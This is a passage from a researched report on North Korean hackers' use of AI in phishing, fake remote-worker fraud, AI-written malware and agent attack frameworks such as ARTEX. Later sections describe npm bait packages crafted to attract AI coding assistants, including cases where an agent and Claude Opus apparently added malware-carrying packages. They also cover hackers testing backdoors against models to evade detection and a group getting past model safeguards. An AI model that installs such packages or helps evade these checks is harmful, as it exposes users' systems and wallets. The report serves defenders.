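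An email's subject can matter far more than who wrote it. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed about 19,500 employees of a hospital system for eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked on a message about updating their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. If this holds elsewhere, hackers gain more from learning what a target expects to receive than from a model's good grammar, and UNC2970's research into jobs and salaries may help it more than polished sentences do.

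### Would state hackers see the same gains?

AI probably doesn't raise the hackers' click rates, at least where they already write well. Kimsuky has spent more than a decade writing to Korea specialists, often with stolen documents as bait. Its emails are closer to the expert-written ones, which had a 54% click rate, than to the generic ones, which had 12%, and AI had no clear advantage over the experts. A group working in an unfamiliar language, as UNC1069 did with its Spanish messages, could gain much more. The experiments compared AI with fluent professionals, so they provide little evidence about how much it helps a writer who would otherwise have sent bad Spanish.

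The experiments also counted a click on a link as success, which is only an early step in these attacks. In Kimsuky's 2026 campaign, the victim had to open an archive and then a disguised shortcut. UNC1069's victim had to trust a contact, join a call and run commands. None of the four experiments tested a conversation lasting days or weeks, where a model that never gets tired or forgets its persona might help most. Such a conversation also creates the most chances for a wrong detail to expose the hacker.

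The readers differed too, since a study volunteer or hospital employee doesn't expect a foreign intelligence service to write, while some diplomats in Seoul get such emails regularly. Companies that run phishing tests also normally let the messages through their own spam filters, which real attackers have to get past.

Time savings carry over more easily. If an operator needs 30 minutes to research and write a personalized email and AI cuts this to three, the operator can send ten times as many in a day. Even if the AI emails worked only half as well, the operator would still deceive five times as many people. Microsoft similarly says that greater efficiency leads directly to greater scale in operations run for money.

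How much this helps depends on the number of suitable targets. Jade Sleet can approach thousands of programmers, any of whom might hold the keys to a company's cryptocurrency. Kimsuky wants the views of officials and scholars who specialize in North Korea, many of whom know one another. There are too few of them for Kimsuky to write to ten times as many.

Sending more emails also makes discovery more likely. If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of reporting a message, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients reports it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten recipients and more than 99% for a hundred. One report can be enough for a security firm to find the server and block it for everyone. A thief who needs one rich victim can accept being blocked and set up a new server, but a spy who hopes to read an ambassador's email for a year has good reason to send few emails.

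## How do North Korea's fake remote workers use AI?

North Korea's fake remote workers use AI to invent careers, answer interview questions and write the emails and code their jobs require. They still rely on people for much of the rest, especially to receive the company's laptop. Microsoft calls these workers Jasper Sleet and, according to IntelFusions, ranked them in October 2026 among the three North Korean groups that have made AI part of their whole workflow.

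Some of the workers recorded their own screens during job interviews and staff meetings, which gives outsiders an unusually close view of the fraud. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, from the American security company Recorded Future, describes these videos. PurpleDelta is the company's name for the workers, and it overlaps with Jasper Sleet and Famous Chollima.

### A scheme older than ChatGPT

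The US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned companies about North Korean IT workers in May 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to WaterISAC, a security network for American water utilities, the advisory aimed to help employers avoid hiring these workers by accident. The security firm Group-IB traced one set of fake developer profiles back to at least 2021. The basic scheme has five steps, and none of them requires AI:

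1. The worker steals, buys or borrows an identity.
2. The worker applies for remote jobs and attends the interviews, or sends a stand-in.
3. The employer posts a laptop to a helper, often at a laptop farm, and the worker controls it from abroad.
4. The worker does the job or passes it to someone else.
5. The employer pays into a helper's account or in cryptocurrency, and the money moves on towards North Korea.

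The American firm Nisos gives the best description of the first step. A suspected North Korean applied there in 2025 for a job designing AI systems. *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* recounts how the firm worked with law enforcement and used the applicant as an unwitting source for several months. This led it to a cell of up to 22 people, which *People, Process, Personas* describes. The cell bought personal details from brokers for $20 to $200 an item and checked that the social security numbers were valid. It also got driving licences through state websites, had them posted to American helpers and then altered the photographs. When an employer asked for references, members vouched for one another.

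The last step, laundering the workers' earnings, also takes helpers. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury accused two Russians of each laundering about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency the workers had earned. The Treasury also sanctioned a North Korean in Russia whose job was to watch the workers and make sure they met their earnings targets.

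### Inventing an applicant

The workers first use AI to create false identities. According to Microsoft, they have asked AI systems for lists of names from a particular culture and for matching email addresses. They also have AI pick out the required skills from job adverts, then fit each identity to the role. They used an app called Faceswap to put their own faces into stolen identity documents and to make polished portraits for their résumés. Some used the same portrait, slightly altered, for several identities.

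The workers in Recorded Future's report set up a separate ChatGPT assistant for each false identity, to keep its answers in character and its life story consistent. Another assistant wrote résumés that described a senior software engineer with experience at real organisations, and tailored them to each job advert.

With this help, they sometimes sent 60 or more applications a day. Tailoring 60 applications by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take 20 hours. They kept shared spreadsheets of who had applied where, and sometimes applied for the same job under several names. One group applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025.

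The cell that Nisos followed kept count of its results, and Nisos (2026) published the totals for December 2024 to September 2025.

| Stage | Total | Average per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 166,893 | 7,586 |
| Interviews | 21,645 | 984 |
| Job offers | 76 | 3.5 |

About 13% of applications led to an interview, but only one interview in 285 led to an offer. Some of those interviews may have been later rounds for the same job, which would make the true success rate somewhat better. Even so, each worker averaged about five interviews per working day and got only three or four offers, so AI can't have made these candidates very convincing. But it made applying so easy that the scheme was worthwhile even though they failed nearly every time, since a single job paid between $55,000 and $230,000 a year.

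The two investigations may partly cover the same people. Two of the VPN addresses that Nisos linked to its applicant also appear on Recorded Future's list, and the periods overlap. Both belong to Astrill VPN, whose customers can share addresses, so the match is only a hint. Still, adding the two sets of figures would be unwise.

### Getting through the interview

In the recordings, a program transcribes the interviewer's speech, and the worker pastes the question into ChatGPT and reads the answer aloud. Recorded Future saw workers repeat ChatGPT word for word even when it was wrong. This is strong evidence that they depended on it, because someone who knew the subject and spoke good English would have corrected the mistake.

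Microsoft has seen workers use voice-changing software to hide their accents. Nisos found accent-training apps, which take more effort but leave nothing for the interviewer to notice.

The evidence that workers change their faces live on video is weaker. In September 2024, British sanctions officials listed refusal to turn on a camera as a warning sign, and by January 2025 the FBI was warning that workers used face-swapping in video interviews. Recorded Future thinks the workers adapted to the suspicion, but its recordings show them getting live answers from AI, not swapping faces.

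Many workers still send another person to interviews instead. The cell that Nisos followed paid Americans, whom it called "natives", to attend interviews and take drug tests. On 31 July, several governments jointly warned in the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) that workers increasingly use stand-ins for interviews and sometimes for in-person meetings.

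*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes a recruit called Jasmine, who belonged to a cell that McKenzie had talked their way into. She had no technical skills and had never been to an interview, but the cell chose her as a "caller" for her spoken English. Within days she was talking to a client's chief executive, while other members did the technical work. The cell would have had little reason to recruit her if it could have relied on AI to carry a live conversation.

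### The laptop at someone else's house

*Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers*, a report by the security firm Huntress, reconstructs how one company laptop reached a helper in July 2026. An IT contractor set the laptop up on 24 July, and the new employee's account was in use by the 27th. On the 31st, the laptop joined a home Wi-Fi network. Just over four hours later, someone plugged in a PiKVM, a small device for controlling a computer remotely through a web browser. It needs no software on the laptop, so a company that only looks for remote-control programs will miss it.

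The user then tested the sound and microphone. Four days later, someone attached a device that feeds video from another source into Zoom as if it came from a webcam. Huntress doesn't report whether that video was a deepfake or came from the worker's own camera abroad. The employer had noticed that the new hire was reluctant to appear on camera and refused to show the room.

### Doing the job

Once hired, the workers use AI much as other employees do. Microsoft says they use it to translate messages, help with replies to colleagues, answer technical questions, and write pieces of code. AI also helps one person keep a consistent tone across several false identities.

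Anthropic (2025) divides the workers' use of its Claude models into four kinds:

| Use of Claude | Share |
|---|---|
| Building the parts of websites and apps that users see | 61% |
| Other programming and scripts | 26% |
| Preparing for interviews | 10% |
| Programming for servers | 3% |

About 80% of the use appeared to come from people who already had jobs. Anthropic concluded that the workers depended on Claude completely and couldn't write basic code or professional English without it. The company wrote its own examples to illustrate what it had seen, including questions about how to use Outlook and what the emoticon "^_^" means. In a shorter account, it also argued that North Korea used to spend years training each worker and that AI had removed this bottleneck.

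The records show some people relying heavily on Claude, but they don't establish "complete dependency". Anthropic sees what people ask its model but not what they do without it, so skilled programmers who rarely need help appear in the records much less than beginners. Some of the accounts may also have belonged to people like Jasmine, who were never meant to do the programming.

Other evidence suggests that the workers' abilities vary. The governments behind the July 2026 alert say the workers are often highly skilled. In one of Recorded Future's videos, a manager praises a worker's coding while complaining about missed meetings, though ChatGPT or a colleague may have written the code. Another worker's Telegram contact, who would be away for a birthday, advised choosing an easy task in the meantime. The cell that Nisos followed also passed some work to outsiders. AI has probably let North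 Korea place people it would once have had to train for longer, but nobody has shown how many.

AI also makes it easier to hold several jobs. ChatGPT can draft messages for each identity, but the worker can't speak in two meetings at once. Recorded Future saw one person run at least four identities, and another attend an interview as "Michael Brown" while employed elsewhere as "Patrick". When meetings clashed, the workers tended to put new interviews ahead of existing jobs, and their managers complained about the absences.

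### Has the fraud spread beyond IT?

*North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described five likely North Korean workers from Huntress' cases that year. Three worked for an Australian healthcare organisation, one for a financial firm and one in sales and marketing.

Five workers are too few to prove a trend, and a job at a healthcare company may not involve medical work. Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (2025) had already found North Korean IT workers pursuing jobs in finance, healthcare and other industries. But the healthcare jobs were largely technical, such as building mobile apps and patient-record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *North Korean IT workers target healthcare jobs*. Huntress goes further, listing sales, marketing and "the medical profession" among the five workers' roles,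 though it doesn't describe any medical duties.

AI could make such a move easier, since a model can write sales emails as readily as code. But Huntress doesn't credit AI with the change, and some of the deception was crude. Two of the Australian workers had supplied electricity bills apparently based on a cheap online template, with "clutter" misspelled as "dlutter". Someone had photographed their passports eight minutes apart. The sales worker's documents carried a real person's details and an altered photograph, which an ordinary image editor could have produced.

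The link to North Korea is also less certain in Australia than in Recorded Future's cases. The three used Astrill and were most active at 9 a.m. Pyongyang time, but that is also within working hours in China and Australia. In its cases, Recorded Future found passwords that look random in Latin letters but spell Korean phrases, such as "my mother", on a Korean keyboard. Some of the workers it investigated also checked the time in Pyongyang.

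### How many workers, and how much money?

UN experts estimated in 2023 that there were 3,000 to 10,000 of these workers, according to *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* by the security firm Flare. Flare also cites a figure of more than 100,000 North Koreans working abroad, but that includes people in clothing factories and on building sites. According to Greig (2026) in *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, the IT workers live in China and about 40 other countries. Some work from North Korea itself.

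The US Treasury estimates that the scheme brought in nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. That is about $80,000 each for 10,000 workers, which fits the salaries Nisos saw. If there were only 3,000 workers, it would be about $267,000 each, more than the best-paid of those jobs. Either the number of workers is nearer the top of the UN range, many of them hold several jobs, or the Treasury's total includes income other than wages.

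Investigators have traced only a small part of this money. SC Media's *North Korea’s IT worker scheme funds Russia’s war effort, report finds* (2026) reports that the security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million through a sanctioned North Korean arms company between December 2025 and February 2026. At that rate the company would receive about $8 million a year, or 1% of the Treasury's total. DTEX found that the scheme funds domestic programmes as well as weapons, including weapons for Russia.

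Counts of employers vary even more. Gerut (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that hundreds of new companies had hired North Korean developers in the previous year. American prosecutors have pursued the helpers as well as the workers. *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms* (Reddy, 2026) reports that they charged 14 people and seized 187 devices in October 2026. The figures below measure different things and probably overlap, so they can't be added.

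| What investigators counted | Number | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations where workers had first interviews | About 5,000 | To mid-2025 | Okta, cited by Becker's Hospital Review |
| US companies that employed workers in one set of cases | Over 100 | Announced mid-2025 | WaterISAC |
| Organisations that probably employed the workers in the recordings | At least 10 | Published August 2026 | Recorded Future |
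| Accounts that Microsoft disrupted | Thousands | Published March 2026 | Microsoft |

Anthropic also closed the accounts it found in 2025, but said only that there were a large number.

### Why a false employee is a security threat

Employers give new programmers a password, a laptop and often the source code, so a fake worker doesn't have to break in. Huntress points out that the security team has no stolen account to detect, and that the worker may be doing the job properly. Paying the worker can also break sanctions law, even if the worker steals nothing.

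The July 2026 alert links the workers to thefts of data and cryptocurrency, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused them of using sensitive data to extort large payments from businesses. *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* (Chukwu, 2026) argues that companies should therefore treat identity checks as part of security and not leave them to the personnel department.

Theft doesn't seem to be the usual aim, though. Nisos found that the cell it studied concentrated on salaries and avoided cybersecurity jobs, where colleagues might have caught them. Recorded Future worries that the recorded staff meetings could have intelligence value, but the workers also recorded their job interviews, so they may have just needed help following the English. Either way, the employer's private discussions ended up on a North Korean's computer. Workers who paste company code or questions from meetings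 into a chatbot also send that material to an AI provider, perhaps without the employer's approval.

The danger may be greatest when the job is about to end. A worker who wants a steady salary has good reason not to steal, but that reason disappears once the employer becomes suspicious. Huntress notes reports of workers extorting companies that had found them out. In one of Recorded Future's cases, an administrator locked a company laptop while a helper still had it, and the worker told the helper to try reinstalling the operating system so that they could sell the laptop.

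## How much of their malware does AI write?

AI writes some of North Korea's malware, but nobody can say how much. The clearest proof comes from HexagonalRodent, a group of cryptocurrency thieves that accidentally leaked some of the instructions it had given an AI model. In most other cases, investigators infer AI's role from the style of the code. The malware so far is of familiar kinds, but the hackers can probably now rewrite and replace it faster.

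The American security firm Expel began tracking HexagonalRodent in October 2025, after malware infected a customer's network. Hutchins (2026), in *Inside Lazarus*, attributes the group to North Korea with high confidence and, with slightly less confidence, places it within Famous Chollima, a label that also covers fake remote workers. Expel has seen no sign that the group does fake remote work now, but suspects it may have started out doing so.

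### A job offer with a coding test

HexagonalRodent mainly targets Web3 developers, programmers who build software for cryptocurrencies and blockchains. The attack takes advantage of a normal step in hiring:

1. A supposed recruiter contacts the developer, often on LinkedIn, or the developer answers a fake job advert.
2. The recruiter sends a coding test to do at home, such as finding the faults in a small project. Many real employers do the same.
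3. The project contains a backdoor, hidden code that lets the attackers in. One kind runs as soon as the developer opens the folder in Visual Studio Code, a popular editor that can start tasks automatically.
4. A second backdoor sits in the project's own code, in case the first fails or the developer uses another editor. It runs when the developer runs the project.

The group uses three malicious programs, BeaverTail, OtterCookie and InvisibleFerret. All three let the attackers run commands on an infected computer, and BeaverTail and OtterCookie also steal passwords. Other North Korean teams have their own versions of all three.

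For some campaigns, the group invented whole companies, with a website, job adverts and executives on LinkedIn. The hackers generated many of the executives' portraits with AI and stole others from real people's social media. They registered one of the companies in Mexico. Hutchins thinks this works better than approaching strangers, but it takes much longer to prepare, and one applicant who gets suspicious can expose the whole company.

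In March 2026, the group apparently also carried out a supply chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. Fast-draft, an add-on for code editors, began installing malware that contacted a server Expel had already linked to HexagonalRodent. OtterCookie had infected someone with the same full name as the add-on's developer on 9 March, nine days before the tampering became public. The hackers probably found the developer's login among the passwords they had stolen.

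### How Expel saw inside the group

The hackers managed their victims through web pages. The part of a web page that draws the screen runs in the visitor's browser, so Expel could study its code without logging in. Expel then built an imitation of the server behind each page and filled it with invented data, which showed what the hackers would see. One page let the hackers search stolen passwords, and others let them control a victim's screen or browse the victim's files.

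The last page listed cryptocurrency wallets by team and team member, but had no buttons for moving money. Expel thinks managers used it to track their staff's performance.

A configuration mistake then exposed the database behind that page. It held 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected systems, sorted under six team numbers and 31 campaign codes. If each code belongs to one person, HexagonalRodent has 31 operators. The same team numbers and campaign codes appear in the malware, which ties the database to the attacks. The victim count therefore comes from the hackers' own records, which makes it much better evidence than an estimate based on one security firm's customers.

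### Why $12 million is a ceiling

The wallets added to the database between January and March 2026 held up to $12 million. If the other two counts cover the same months, that is about ten wallets and up to $4,400 per infected system.

The hackers may have stolen far less. Anyone who has a wallet's address can look up its balance on the blockchain, but moving the money requires a secret code called the private key. The database held no private keys, so Expel couldn't tell which wallets the hackers were able to empty. Many owners also used hardware tokens, small devices that protect a wallet even when someone else controls the computer.

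Hutchins tried to add up the actual thefts and found it essentially impossible, because the wallets held thousands of kinds of token and the hackers mostly moved money through new addresses. Expel did trace money from at least 13 wallets to an address that North Korea is known to run, which has received more than $1.1 million since 2023. Some of that money may have come from other groups, so that figure isn't a reliable minimum either.

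Even the full $12 million would be small by North Korean standards. At that rate, the group would steal $48 million a year, about 2% of North Korea's estimated cryptocurrency thefts in 2025.

### Which parts AI wrote

Expel found the group using ChatGPT and the AI code editor Cursor, but the evidence that AI wrote the malware varies by program. It is weakest for BeaverTail and OtterCookie, which did much of the stealing. Both have existed for some time, and the group runs them through a commercial tool that scrambles the code and strips out the programmer's comments, so Expel can't tell how the hackers first wrote them.

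The loader, a small program that starts the other two, at one point contained emoji and comments explaining every step. Hutchins calls this typical of AI-written code but "not a smoking gun".

The evidence is much stronger for two newer tools, which the group was still developing when Expel found them. One was a web page for reading victims' keystrokes. The hackers had leaked some of the prompts they used to generate the code, and had left the code unscrambled and full of emoji. Hutchins concludes that both tools were entirely "vibe coded", meaning someone described what they wanted and let a model write the program.

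AI may therefore have helped with the bait and the loader, but nobody has shown that AI-written malware was responsible for the 2,726 infections.

OpenAI told Expel that a small number of accounts had made limited use of ChatGPT, asking about subjects such as password recovery, server security and recovering cryptocurrency wallets, all of which have legitimate uses. OpenAI said its models had refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests and had given the hackers no new capabilities. Hutchins, by contrast, describes heavy use of AI. Both descriptions can be true, since Cursor's customers can choose models from several companies. Cursor blocked the hackers' accounts and contacted other model providers.

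### When the targets had AI check the test

Some applicants asked an AI model to check the coding test before they ran it. The leading models often found the backdoor easily, and several applicants then publicly exposed the fake recruiters.

Members of the group responded by asking American models to check the group's own tests for malware. Hutchins believes they wanted to learn what the models would catch and then hide the backdoors better. This gives attackers an advantage because they can keep trying until something gets through. If a model had a 10% chance of missing each new version, independently of the others, it would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of missing at least one of 20 versions.

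Expel doesn't report whether the method worked. A backdoor that gets past one model may not get past another, and the applicant chooses which model to use. Testing on a local model would keep AI providers from seeing the malware, but passing that test would be less useful if applicants use stronger models.

### Coral Sleet, Sapphire Sleet and Kimsuky

Microsoft has found similar signs of AI in OtterCookie code from a group it calls Coral Sleet. The code marked successes with green ticks and errors with red crosses, and one comment, "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed", sounds like an AI assistant telling its user about unfinished work. Expel can't reliably match HexagonalRodent to other firms' names for groups, so HexagonalRodent and Coral Sleet may partly be the same people.

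According to Microsoft, Coral Sleet's abilities have grown quickly because it uses AI to write, improve and rebuild parts of its malware. The group has also got past a model's safeguards to produce malicious code. Microsoft says people still decide what to build and when to use it.

In October, Microsoft added that Coral Sleet had been inserting malware into private GitHub repositories since April 2026. Only invited users can open a private repository, and they have little reason to distrust code that seems to come from a colleague. According to IntelFusions, Microsoft thinks the group's set routine for this was "highly likely" produced by an AI development platform. The account doesn't suggest that a model also picks the repositories or breaks into them.

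IntelFusions also reports that Sapphire Sleet "likely" used AI in August 2026, when it compromised software connected with the programming language Rust. The malware compiled .NET code, turning readable instructions into a working program, while it ran. This gives security software less to find beforehand, and Microsoft considered the malware a marked improvement on the group's earlier tools. The improvement doesn't prove that AI wrote the code, since the group may have gained a better programmer. IntelFusions doesn't name the compromised software or explain why Microsoft suspects AI.

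Kaspersky's *Kimsuky targets organizations with PebbleDash-based tools*, published on Securelist in May 2026, describes a Kimsuky backdoor called HelloDoor. Kaspersky first saw it in August 2025, a year before the Genians warning. HelloDoor's messages for its own developer contained emoji, so Kaspersky concluded that an AI model had probably produced them. But the messages also included "decrytion failed" and "autorum failed". Language models seldom make such spelling mistakes, so a person had probably edited the code before or after the model worked on it.

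HelloDoor is written in Rust, which Kimsuky rarely uses. Kaspersky argues that the malware's simple structure, and the lack of any other known Rust malware from the group, support the idea that AI wrote it. Someone who barely knows Rust could get a model to write a short program in it, but a programmer learning the language without AI might also start with something simple, so this adds little to the evidence from the emoji.

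The program can do little more than change folders, pause, set itself to start with Windows and run commands. A newer Kimsuky backdoor, httpMalice, accepts 12 commands and can take screenshots and copy whole folders, yet Securelist reports no signs that AI helped write it. If AI helped write the first program but not httpMalice, the AI-assisted one is among the group's least capable.

### How analysts recognise AI-written code

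Analysts look for habits that are common in AI-written code and rare in malware that people write by hand:

- **Emoji.** They are awkward to type on a desktop keyboard, so programmers rarely bother.
- **Chatty comments.** AI models tend to explain each step in formal, correct English. Malware authors usually write few comments, and those are short and full of slang.
- **Over-built structure.** The code may have more layers and reusable parts than the task needs.
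- **Odd names.** Functions may have long names that state the obvious, or the same thing may have different names in different files.
- **Leftover conversation.** Sometimes the hackers forget to delete a model's reply or their own prompt.

The last is by far the best evidence. The others only change the odds, by an amount that depends on how common they are in each kind of code:

odds of AI after seeing a sign = odds before × (share of AI-written code with the sign ÷ share of other code with it)

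Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of AI-written malware contains emoji and only 1% of other malware does. If an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI wrote a sample, finding emoji would raise that to about 97%. Finding none would lower it only to about 41%, so the absence of emoji would be weak evidence against AI use.

Those odds weaken as AI-written code spreads. A hacker who copies an AI-written file from a public project will copy its emoji too. If the share of other malware with emoji rose from 1% to 10%, finding them would give odds of only 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. A hacker can also write a program by hand and then ask a model to tidy it up and add comments. The result would look AI-written even though a person had done the difficult part.

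Analysts can also miss AI's work. Tools that scramble code remove the comments, and so do compilers, which turn source code into finished applications. Users can also tell a model not to write comments. Short completions that an editor such as Cursor suggests in the middle of a line may leave no trace.

This skews the evidence towards careless hackers. A skilled programmer who uses AI and then removes the traces won't appear in these reports, so we can't conclude from them that AI mainly helps people with little skill. The table lists the evidence roughly from strongest to weakest. It includes PromptMink, a malware family that targets cryptocurrency developers.

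| Group | Malware | Evidence of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HexagonalRodent | Two tools under development | Leaked prompts | Hutchins |
| Famous Chollima | PromptMink | A model's question left in a file | Pezo |
| Coral Sleet | OtterCookie | Emoji, conversational comments | Microsoft |
| HexagonalRodent | Loader | Emoji, step-by-step comments | Hutchins |
| Kimsuky | HelloDoor | Emoji in messages | Securelist |
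| Sapphire Sleet | August 2026 malware | Not explained | IntelFusions |

### When the coding assistant takes the bait

PromptMink spreads through npm, a public library of ready-made JavaScript packages. Programmers usually add packages as dependencies rather than write everything themselves, and each package can bring in others automatically. AI coding assistants also add packages when they build programs.

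Pezo (2026) explains in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* that the attackers published two layers of packages. The bait packages performed real cryptocurrency tasks and contained no malicious code, so anyone who checked only those would find nothing wrong. Their dependencies included many popular, harmless packages and a few from the second layer, which held the malware.

This arrangement also made the malware easy to replace. When npm removed one malicious package on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under another name that day and pointed the bait packages to it. The bait packages stayed online and kept whatever reputation they had built up. Pezo, a researcher at the security firm ReversingLabs, counted 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months.

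ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima because of its targets, persistence and server setup. The Hacker News (2026) described another malicious npm package with suspected links to Contagious Interview, North Korea's fake-interview campaign.

AI had a part on both sides of PromptMink. The attackers used it to write the malware, and in one package they left behind a model's question about whether it should "also obfuscate the README a bit". A README is the file that tells users what a package does. Pezo then found two cases in which AI may have chosen the bait:

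- In January 2026, an AI agent called Zora posted on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency token. It explained that one of the bait packages had a function it needed.
- On 28 February, someone added the same bait to an automated cryptocurrency trading program, apparently an entry in a programming competition. The project's records list Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author of that change. The malware could then steal the login details that gave access to users' wallets.

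The second record shows that Claude worked on the change, but not whether Claude found the package or the developer asked for it. The Zora case is better evidence of an AI making the choice, though it relies on the agent's own explanation.

ReversingLabs also says that the packages deceived AI assistants more effectively than human developers, but two cases can't establish that without a count of the people who installed the packages. Pezo suspects that assistants were the intended target, partly because the packages were so numerous and so highly praised in their READMEs. This is plausible because an assistant looking for a particular function may rely heavily on the description. But a good description attracts people too, and bait packages existed long before AI assistants.

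Pezo points out that attackers can test a package description on the same model their victims use and revise it until the model recommends the package, which they can't do with a person they hope to fool.

Hackers can also exploit a coding assistant without manipulating the model. *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a case that Google described on 16 November. MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, Google's name for Sapphire Sleet, used fake recruiters and fake meeting pages to get into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. The group then changed a settings file in the companies' code repositories. When a victim's colleague opened the project in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code automatically downloaded a backdoor called SOMBERMEME.

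The attack needed no flaw in Claude Code, because the settings file can include commands that run when the assistant starts. Teams can share this file so that everyone's assistant works the same way. HexagonalRodent had used a similar feature of Visual Studio Code in its coding tests. The program surrounding the model followed the hackers' settings, although the headline of Reddy's article, which describes the hackers as "using" an AI assistant to spread malware, could suggest that the model itself did something harmful. Google had already warned in September that AI coding tools were greatly increasing the risk of supply chain attacks, according to *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026).

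### New malware, or the old kind made faster?

The malware in the known cases mostly does things that hackers' programs could do long before language models. HexagonalRodent's AI-written tools read keystrokes, HelloDoor runs commands, and PromptMink steals passwords and files. Hutchins calls HexagonalRodent's AI-generated malware "neither novel nor particularly evasive".

Hutchins had argued that AI would do little to make malware easier to develop. Models learn from published examples, so they tend to reproduce well-known techniques, which security software is most likely to recognise. He partly withdrew the argument because of HexagonalRodent. The group attacks individuals, most of whom have no security software on their own computers, so its malware doesn't need to be hard to detect.

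A few applicants opened the coding test on a work computer, where leading EDR products raised no alarm until their makers had added the addresses of the hackers' servers. Hutchins attributes this mainly to the choice of languages. BeaverTail and OtterCookie run on Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, and InvisibleFerret is written in Python. Node.js and Python are normal on a developer's machine, so the malware looks like everyday work. Handwritten malware in the same languages would have the same advantage.

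The best sign that the hackers are working faster is how easily they now switch programming languages. PromptMink began in JavaScript, appeared in Python on 23 February 2026 and had appeared in Rust by 17 March. It also gained new abilities, including copying a victim's entire source code. Rewriting a program in an unfamiliar language used to take a programmer considerable time, and Microsoft lists it among the tasks that AI speeds up. Switching languages helps attackers because security software that recognises one version may miss the next. The 300 versions average more than one a day, but they are weaker evidence because at least some were old code under a new name.

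It is harder to show that AI lets less skilled people write malware. The leaked prompts and forgotten replies suggest inexperience, which would fit Expel's theory that some of the group were once fake remote workers. But experienced programmers make careless mistakes too, and nobody has published a comparison of how long these groups took to write malware before and after they had AI. AI may have helped Sapphire Sleet, already a capable group, to improve, if Microsoft is right that AI was involved.

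A new kind of malware would query an AI model while it runs, for example to rewrite its own code on each computer. Microsoft says researchers have found early examples, but describes them as experimental and limited by unreliable results and delays. None of the North Korean malware described here is known to work this way. Kimsuky had collected C# libraries that could support it, but Genians found no finished program. Two other North Korean groups started using autonomous attack tools in October 2026, but these direct an attack from outside the victim's computer.

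## Do AI agents now carry out the attacks?

AI agents now do much of the work in some break-ins, but people still direct the attacks. Two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, began using an agent framework called ARTEX in late October 2026. Microsoft reported this within days, before it could have seen much of how the groups used ARTEX. Other hackers carried out the best-documented ARTEX attacks, so the speed of those attacks is only weak evidence of what North Korea can do.

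### How an attack agent works

According to CyberScoop, Microsoft found that by March 2026 North Korean groups were already using AI inside victims' networks to analyse unfamiliar systems, locate sensitive records and study security controls. Most hackers who used AI then had it generate text or code and did not run it as an agent. A hacker who gets advice from a chatbot still has to run each suggested command and report the result back to it.

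An agent runs the commands itself. ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which specialists attack a company's systems with its permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it free of charge on GitHub in July 2026. Two accounts, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI Attacks With ARTEX*, describe roughly this process:

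1. A person states a goal in ordinary language.
2. A "planner" agent divides the task into steps with results that the system can check.
3. "Worker" agents choose a tool for each step and run it.
4. The system checks the result, and the agents try a variation or move on.
5. The system reports back to the operator.

The checking matters because small failures add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and each works 95% of the time. All 20 will work about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the system notices every failure and retries once with the same odds, each step fails only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and the whole attack works about 95% of the time. The real gain is smaller, since a second try often fails for the same reason as the first.

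ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator must connect one. The FBI lists American and Chinese models among those that work with it, and says attackers mostly choose DeepSeek's Flash models. These are cheap and capable, and show no sign of refusing requests that the user presents as penetration testing. IntelFusions doesn't report which model the North Korean groups connected, or whether it ran locally or on a hosted service.

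CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the American government's cybersecurity agency, explains that such programs target the same flaws in the same ways as before. But they let attackers go after more organisations and try more routes into each.

### Studying known flaws in bulk

In May 2026, months before Microsoft saw North Koreans with ARTEX, Google reported that the North Korean group APT45 had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to AI to analyse publicly known software flaws and check exploits for them. APT45 is Google's former name for Onyx Sleet, one of the two groups that later took up ARTEX, so that group already had experience of automating this kind of work.

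Known flaws are useful to attackers because many organisations take weeks or months to install a fix. Exploits that researchers publish often need changes before they work. Checking 1,000 of them by hand, at half an hour each, would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. APT45 may have covered far fewer flaws, since a single one can take many prompts.

Google concluded that the group had built a stronger stock of exploits than it could practically have managed without AI, but doesn't name any flaw that the group then used against a victim. The repeated prompts suggest that a program was sending them, which goes further than asking a chatbot for advice. However, Google doesn't report that the model attacked anyone's network.

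Google also saw hackers trying out the agent programs OpenClaw and OneClaw alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems. It mentioned this just after describing the APT45 case but didn't identify the hackers.

One case in the same study involved criminals with no stated link to North Korea who had an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. Google had high confidence that AI had helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit let attackers with a valid username and password get around the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google said only that North Korean hackers had "significant interest" in using AI to find flaws.

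### From experiments to wide use

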